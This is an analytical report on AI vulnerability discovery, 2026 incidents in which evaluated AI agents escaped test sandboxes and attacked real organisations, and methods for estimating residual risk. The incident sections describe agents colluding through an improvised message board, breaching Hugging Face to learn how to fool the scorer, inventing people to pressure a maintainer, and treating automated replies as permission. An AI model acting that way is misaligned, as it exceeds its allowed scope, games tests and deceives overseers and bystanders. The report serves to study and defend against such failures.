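Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, and its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

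Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% were both real and serious. The model therefore often overrated the severity of real flaws.

Repairs have been much slower. By late May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reporting because they needed time to write patches. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8% of all findings. Only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* also criticises Anthropic for releasing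 too little detail for outsiders to judge its claims.

Companies can patch faster when the code is their own. Anthropic says that business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Neither this figure nor the Firefox figure shows that a whole class of vulnerability has disappeared, because Anthropic's update doesn't sort the flaws by type of weakness.

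The program in the earlier example has 1,000 memory errors because its programmers add 400 a year and each lasts 2.5 years on average. If AI cuts that lifetime to six months, the total eventually settles at 400 × 0.5 = 200. Faster repair therefore removes most of the errors, but it can't clear the class while programmers keep adding new ones.

If developers also write all new code in a memory-safe language, the old errors disappear much sooner. After two years about 18 of the original 1,000 would remain, compared with about 449 at the old rate of repair. But developers would initially have to fix errors at a rate of 2,000 a year instead of 400. A large company might manage that with AI-written patches, while the volunteers who maintain much open-source software are already struggling with the reports they have.

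## Can limits be enforced on a capable agent?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents taking security tests set by AI companies broke into the systems of at least four organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. A developer who can't list everything an agent might do has to rely on limits that hold whatever the agent tries. In these cases, some limits failed and others were missing.

### The Hugging Face incident

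ExploitGym tests whether a model can write a working exploit for a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct connection to the internet. Agents could still install software through a shared internal package service that could contact outside servers. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI identifies this service as the agents' main route out. Agents found previously unknown flaws in it, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI linked it to its own test.

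Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, sent over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part, but over 90% of the 533 active on the board during the attack quickly joined it.

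Many of these agents had tasks that they could not complete as instructed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, but they discussed that rule at length and kept looking for ways around it, so it did not work as a limit.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. If so, better protection for the answers would not have removed the motive. However, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

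### Open connections and unclear permissions

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open. The models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

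The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases.

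The UK's AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran one security challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

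In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm from the agents' actions, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. No agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. OpenAI explains that the instructions named the networks agents were allowed to attack and some systems they had to leave alone, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet.

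AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local systems. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An approval step like this limits an agent only if someone considers the request.

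### What the test conditions imply for ordinary use

In all four cases, the testers had switched off classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous activity) to measure what the models could do without them.

| Case | Internet access | Limit that failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Blocked, except through shared services | The service between the sandbox and the internet |
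| Anthropic, April to July | Open by mistake | The network isolation that the prompt described |
| AISI, July | Open on purpose | The intended scope of the task, which the instructions left partly unstated |
| AISI, September | Simulated | The scope of the task, even when the instructions stated it |

The rates therefore don't apply to a product with its normal protections. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with its public coding agent's instructions and software, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and both companies were assessing their own products. Astra may also have behaved differently in the AISI simulation because it detected signs that the simulation wasn't real.

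The conditions are closer to those inside AI companies, which may run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. Ordinary office and programming work also carries some risk. OpenAI tested Astra on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on its staff's use of the coding agent, none of them hacking challenges. Security vendor Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* lists 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, though a flag is not a confirmed breach. In one case Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. At Astra's rate of about one flag per 1,600 tasks, a company whose agents did 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six flags a day.

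### What each approach would have flagged

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response to the Hugging Face incident. Anyone who now asks what a method would have flagged already knows where to look, so the warnings that existed before agents left the sandbox on 8 July are a fairer test of the five approaches than anything investigators found later.

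**A weakness list** would have given reviewers kinds of flaw to look for in the package service, and some of the flaws that agents used were of types that CWE has listed for years. But the particular flaws were unknown, so OpenAI would have had to search for them in another company's product, as well as in everything else OpenAI ran. OpenAI had a reason to start with the package service, because an agent with an impossible task had tried to get out through it on 8 May. Without that clue, OpenAI would have needed luck or hindsight to choose the service. The list would also not have covered the first message board, because agents built it with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability.

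On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the internal network, which the behaviour catalogue ATT&CK lists as a technique. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found agents using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The warning came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but it failed because people expect hacking in a test of hacking skill, and the name of a technique doesn't show whether its target is permitted. An entry for communication between agents that should be isolated would have been more useful. OpenAI is now writing escalation rules for that behaviour.

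**An attack surface count** would have depended on how far the analyst followed each connection. Counting only direct links from the sandbox to the internet gives zero. One step further is the package service, which could contact the internet and which many jobs used with the same credential. Its ratio of damage to effort would have put it near the top of the list. An analyst could have traced these connections without knowing of any flaw, so the method needs little hindsight, although in April many analysts would probably have counted only direct links. The count would also have left out how many agents would be searching, and for how long.

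OpenAI had defences in place before the attack. An outage on 4 July led it to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. Its staff rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the vulnerable paths. Agents still reached the internet through the rebuilt service less than two days after it came online. The repairs mostly closed routes that OpenAI knew about, so they were more like patches than a general exploit mitigation. A general mitigation would have stopped the service from contacting unapproved addresses, whatever flaw an agent found.

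OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after studying this incident, so the claim doesn't show how well it would catch a new one, just as a filter's score on the attacks used to build it doesn't show how well it would block others.

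Under **least privilege**, the agents would have had only the access they needed, which was to read software packages. They did not need to write to a place that other agents could read, and the service did not need to contact arbitrary addresses on their behalf. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to share as little as possible between users applies even more directly, since a separate, read-only copy of the packages for each run would have given agents no shared place to leave messages. Neither rule requires anyone to predict that agents will use the service as a message board. However, the drawbacks of these restrictions are easy to underestimate in hindsight. OpenAI had chosen a shared service partly for reliability, and some of its research needed live access to packages or websites.

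Least privilege and an attack surface count that included indirect connections would have worked best in this incident, because both point to the package service before anyone knows it has a flaw. None of the five would have flagged the impossible tasks, which gave agents a reason to search. Information about those tasks was also available, since ExploitGym's makers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. A reviewer who checked the test as carefully as the network could have removed many of those tasks.

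### Ordinary errors or the weakest limit

Any security team would recognize most of these failures, such as an internet connection that nobody checked, a credential that many jobs shared, and an alert that staff did not act on. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) presents this view from the perspective of security practitioners. Anthropic describes its own cases as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. If these were ordinary errors with known remedies, incidents should become rare once companies apply them, even as models improve.

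Alternatively, a capable agent may find whichever limit is weakest, so every limit would have to hold at once. If so, we would expect agents to switch to another route when one is blocked, and limits that stopped one model to fail against the next.

Closing every route out of a sandbox is demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 routes and each has a 99% chance of being properly closed. If the gaps occur independently, the chance that at least one route is open is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and a persistent agent will probably find any open route. With two independent barriers on every route, each 99% reliable, the chance falls to about 0.2%. OpenAI's plan for overlapping controls follows this logic. The benefit disappears if the barriers share a weak point, such as an administrator's account that can switch both off.

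The failed repair in July fits the weakest-limit view, since agents lost one route and soon found another. A defender of the ordinary-error view can reply that OpenAI had not yet applied the known remedy of removing the service. OpenAI removed it after 20 July.

The results of training are similar. OpenAI built a test from the incident to measure whether a model goes beyond its scope when given a very hard or impossible task. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account, reports rates of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra. In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol. The tests use different tasks, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that OpenAI fixed the behaviour it had seen but not a related one.

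In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges and no planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, though with so few attempts its true success rate could be as low as 78%, at 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

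These models were told to attack, so the result measures their ability, not their tendency to exceed a task. They also had advantages, because the testers had disabled their safeguards, no people were defending the network, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off. A misconfigured router also let them reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines.

That mistake supports both views. It was an ordinary error with a known remedy, but it survived in a network that specialists had designed as a hard target, with the NCSC helping to review its security. The errors behind these failures do look ordinary, but an attacker is now more likely to find them, so a company that used to get away with a few may no longer do so. The NCSC's Peter Haigh takes much the same position. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*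 reports his advice to cut off systems that don't need the internet and deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. He says the necessary tools already exist and only the urgency is new. He also says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

### Remedies since July

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation. If its staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, they applied the opposite presumption. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic is extending its monitoring and its checks on outside partners. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During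 Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted some training.

Unlike removing a connection, monitoring an agent's chain of thought works only if the agent writes down what it is doing. Agents in the Hugging Face incident were explicit about trying to deceive the scorer, but AISI found elsewhere that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. OpenAI agrees that auditors also need other methods.

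No published result yet shows how well the rebuilt environments contain agents. In late September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal, but the intrusion may have happened before the new controls were in place. A direct test would give the newest models impossible tasks inside OpenAI's new sandbox, disconnected from any real systems. It would record how often each layer failed and whether the other layers still contained the model.

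## Can coverage of classes support a probability of harm?

A developer who has defended an agent against every class of failure on a list still needs to know how likely a failure outside the list is. A regulator could compare that probability with a limit. Statisticians can estimate part of it from the failures already seen, but only under conditions that attackers and new uses tend to break.

### The chance that the next observation is new

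Alan Turing worked on this problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), and statisticians now call it the Good–Turing estimate. If someone has made *n* observations, and *f₁* kinds have appeared exactly once, then:

chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

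Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests of an agent and sorts the results by kind, counting ordinary success as one kind. Five kinds of failure each appear exactly once. The estimate is 5 / 10,000 = 0.05%, or one test in 2,000.

This works because a result picked at random from the 10,000 has a 5 in 10,000 chance of being of a kind that appears nowhere among the other 9,999. The next test should have about the same chance of producing a new kind of result.

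The estimate doesn't measure how many kinds remain unseen or how much harm they would do. If people use the agent a million times a day, in the same ways the tests did, about 500 uses a day will produce something the tests never showed, and those may all be harmless or may include a disaster.

The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts failures. If she splits a kind that appeared three times into three narrower kinds that each appeared once, the number of kinds seen once rises from 5 to 8 and the estimate rises from 0.05% to 0.08%, although no test result has changed. If she uses only very broad kinds, the estimate may fall to zero. Even with an estimate of zero, a failure with a 0.03% chance of appearing in each test has a 5% chance of not appearing in any of the 10,000 tests.

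### Counting species in software tests

Marcel Böhme applied these ideas to software in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as a search for species. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input is an observation, and its species might be the path it takes through the code. If the fuzzer has found no errors, the residual risk (the chance that the next input exposes an error) is at most the chance that the next input reaches a new path. With 100 million random inputs and 20 paths seen exactly once (again, invented numbers), that upper limit is about one in 5 million.

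This is close to what a developer of AI agents would want, since nobody has to know what the undiscovered errors are. But many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and try variations on them, instead of picking inputs at random, so the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk for such tools, and they proposed estimators that account for this. An engineer who relied on the ordinary estimators might stop testing when reaching the intended level of risk would take orders of magnitude longer. Engineers know how a fuzzer chooses its next input, but nobody has a comparable account of how an AI agent looks for a way around an obstacle.

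A long search without new discoveries may also mean only that the next discovery would require much more computing power. In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Falk report that doubling the number of machines finds the same known bugs in about half the time, but each new bug may require another doubling.

### When the inputs are not a random sample

An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them at random. If one wording in 2,000 triggers an unseen failure, an attacker who finds it can send it every time, raising the failure rate for their messages from 0.05% to 100%. A Good–Turing estimate that was correct for the tests does not predict this rate. Adaptive attacks have broken published defences that had near-zero failure rates, which shows how much failure rates can differ between testing and attack.

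Ordinary customers can cause the same problem by using the agent differently. Suppose only 100 of the developer's 10,000 tests let the agent use tools, and all five kinds of failure seen only once came from those 100. The estimated chance of an unseen kind of failure is then 5% when the agent can use tools. If half of all real uses involve tools, the overall chance is about 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%, fifty times the original figure. The developer can correct for this if she knows what mix of uses to expect, but only for uses she has tested.

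The estimate also requires independent observations. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged discoveries on a message board, so a route one agent found was soon available to hundreds. Someone who counted each agent as a separate observation would have concluded that new routes were rare while all the agents were learning to use a new one.

### Forecasting a behaviour that tests rarely show

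A developer who already knows which behaviour she fears can ask the narrower question of how often it will occur when far more people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere address this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

A model's answers to the same request vary. If one answer in a hundred is dangerous, a tester who sends the request once will probably miss it. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each request in a sample produces unwanted behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger. By extending that pattern, they could forecast the highest probabilities among up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

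Most of the forecasts in the main tests fell within a factor of ten of the measured value. This helps in judging whether a problem will appear in the first week or probably never. But with that margin of error, a forecast of one case per million requests could mean anything from one per 10 million to one per 100,000. A service that handles 10 million requests could therefore expect anywhere from one case to 100.

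The method also needs requests that resemble those the model will later receive, and somebody has to name the behaviour in advance. It can therefore estimate the probability of a known class that the tests have barely sampled, while the Good–Turing method estimates the combined probability of unseen classes without identifying them. Neither method estimates the probability of harm from a particular class that nobody has named and no test has sampled.

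### Whether vulnerabilities run out

Another way to judge what remains undiscovered is to watch whether discoveries slow down. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, finding and fixing them should eventually leave fewer to report. Two studies of ordinary software reached different conclusions about whether this happens.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla used ICAT, a vulnerability database run by NIST, to test whether the rate of vulnerability discovery fell as products aged. He found no clear evidence that it did, even though he tried to choose assumptions that favoured a fall. Researchers who look for flaws may therefore do little to make software safer, because the supply of flaws may be too large to reduce. Publishing a flaw also helps attackers target people who haven't installed the patch.

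Ozment and Schechter studied the question in one operating system, OpenBSD, in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They examined 7.5 years of development and fifteen versions, and traced each reported vulnerability back to the version that introduced it. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 62% were already there when the study period began, as was 61% of the code in the latest version. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws less often over time. The decline was slow, however, and the median lifetime of these old flaws was at least 2.6 years.

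Ozment and Schechter have the stronger evidence on depletion because they knew when each flaw entered the code. Without that information, new flaws can hide the disappearance of old ones. But they studied only one system, OpenBSD, whose developers were unusually careful about security, so the result may not hold for other software. A falling rate of reports may also mean that people have stopped looking or have reached the limits of their tools. Firefox fixes jumped when Mozilla used a newer AI model, which shows how much the rate depends on the tools used to search.

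AI developers have less time to benefit from the depletion of flaws. If people found a model's flaws as slowly as OpenBSD's old ones, half of which were gone after 2.6 years, about 77% would remain after one year. By then the developer may have released a different model with some of the same flaws and some new ones.

### Building a probability from scenarios

Without a long record of failures, risk modellers construct probabilities from scenarios instead. In the methodology that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, an attack succeeds only if each necessary step succeeds, so the modeller multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If there are several independent routes to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is:

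P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₖ)

With two routes that each have a 10% chance of success, P = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. A modeller can add a "leak", a probability that stands for all the routes missing from the model. A 5% leak would raise the total to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 23%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero, but a modeller cannot tell from the list of known routes whether it should be 5% or 50%.

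Adding detail doesn't necessarily make the model more complete. An expert who estimates how often a state's hackers get into a company's network can draw on past results, including break-ins by methods she has forgotten or never knew. If the modeller instead asks her separately about phishing, stolen passwords and software flaws, her answers will leave out every other method. Murray and colleagues recognise this and avoid splitting a step when the choice of parts would add more error than it removes.

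Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They used ATT&CK's tactics as the steps of each attack. In choosing the scenarios, they favoured attacks that had been common, removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and kept only those in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably.

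These rules are sensible for a first study, but they limit what the results show. In the risk models, AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This doesn't show that AI increases the risk of seven in nine kinds of cyber attack, because the researchers had left out the kinds where they expected AI to have little effect. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight, the researchers relied on language models to simulate experts. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the language models gave lower estimates of total risk, with less uncertainty, than the human experts did.

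The method is especially hard to apply to attacks that AI makes possible for the first time, because it starts from a baseline without AI and estimates how much AI changes it. If amateurs have never attacked the control systems of a uranium processing plant, the baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts. Multiplying zero by any factor gives zero, so the modeller has to invent an absolute number. For threats nobody has thought of, Murray and colleagues say risk modelling would need a different approach altogether.

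### Using categories to search for missing scenarios

Wisakanto and colleagues try to miss fewer scenarios by starting from the AI system instead of familiar attacks. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), their method sorts the system's aspects into four groups: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system has access to) and impact domains (the parts of society it could affect). The assessor considers each aspect and how it interacts with others, and asks what could go wrong if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it.

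An agent that manages a small company's invoices might write very persuasive messages, which someone could use to pressure customers into paying false bills. It might also be poor at matching names, and so may pay the wrong supplier. An assessor who began with a list of known attacks would probably find the first scenario but might miss the second, since it has no attacker. She can also work backwards from a harm, such as the company running out of cash, to its possible causes.

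Categories help an assessor notice some gaps. If she has written nothing under "affordances", she knows she has more to do. But she can fill in every category and still miss a scenario in each. Wide coverage also takes a lot of work. Ten capabilities, ten affordances and ten impact domains give 1,000 combinations, and Murray and colleagues warn that the choice of scenarios could be overwhelming.

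Wisakanto and colleagues do not claim precise probabilities for what they find. According to Touzet and colleagues, they place each scenario in one of several broad bands of likelihood, and estimate it as:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

For example, invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 multiply to 0.001, or one in 1,000. A band around that figure allows for errors in the three estimates but not for a scenario that the assessor never wrote down, so even a wide band may seem more cautious than it is.

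### How far an estimate is a lower bound

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and Wisakanto are among the report's authors, so its criticisms come partly from people who built these methods. The report concludes that many current methods "may essentially function as lower bound estimates of risk" because they leave scenarios out. The experts had no objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI has no past cases to compare with the list of scenarios.

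Calling the result a lower bound is reasonable, but it assumes that the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. Some simplifications in the nine cyber models could inflate those estimates. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, and they don't model how defenders might use AI in response. If safeguards and better defences prevented most of these attacks, the estimate for the nine scenarios could exceed the true risk from all attacks.

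Other simplifications make the estimated risk too low. Most models treat the steps of an attack as independent, but an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If two steps each have a 50% chance of success, both succeed 25% of the time when they are independent, but 50% of the time when the same skill decides both. Modelling these connections takes a lot of work, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. The experts' estimates also describe uncertainty around an average, so they may miss rare attacks that cause enormous losses.

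Researchers cannot check an estimate of the total probability of harm by waiting for the catastrophe it is meant to help prevent. They can test parts of the estimate, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novices complete one step of an attack. Such a test improves the estimate for that step but does not show whether the total omits another route to harm.

### Claims that coverage can support

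Ranking safeguards requires less precise estimates than calculating total harm. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may disagree widely about the annual damage and still agree that one safeguard is more valuable than another. The cyber report likewise recommends using its results for comparisons instead of relying on the exact figures. Such comparisons may be all a company needs to decide where to spend its next million dollars.

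Missing scenarios can still change a ranking. Suppose safeguard A would prevent $60 million of the modelled losses and safeguard B $40 million. If the model omits an attack that would cost $50 million and that only B stops, B is the better choice because it would prevent $90 million in total. Agreement between several models is reassuring only if they don't all omit the same attack. Models that start from the same incident reports and list of ATT&CK tactics may well share an omission.

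Class coverage can also support a conditional argument, such as "if an attacker uses SQL injection against this query, the attack will fail". The evidence for this is excellent if the query is parameterised. The developer of an AI agent might argue that an instruction hidden in an email can't make the agent send money if the agent has no payment tool and no other way to reach one. The argument is useful because a reviewer can check its stated conditions without knowing every possible attack.

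A test can be good evidence for such an argument even if it covers little of the total risk. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider three tests of whether AI can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. They argue that the tests can be suitable for assessing that one scenario, even though they leave out other kinds of cyber attack, such as breaking encryption. Problems arise when someone combines several narrow results into a general claim of safety. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's warning that a convincing argument for safety can hide failures that nobody has examined.

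None of this yields a total probability of harm, which has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm through a known class) + P(harm only through an unknown class)

Suppose good defences cut the first part from 4% a year to 0.1%. That removes almost all the estimated risk from known classes, but the developer can't conclude that the total is 0.1%. The second part might be 0.01% or 10%, and the defences may not have changed it.

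This matters most when a regulator sets an upper limit. The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A lower bound on risk can show that a system exceeds such a limit, but it cannot show that the system meets it. A developer who needs an upper limit may do better to restrict the size of the harm than to estimate its probability. If an agent can spend only $500 from an account it can't refill, direct losses from that account cannot exceed $500, whether the cause is a known class of failure, an unknown one or a simple mistake. That limit is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, and many harms, such as the release of a secret, cannot be capped this way.
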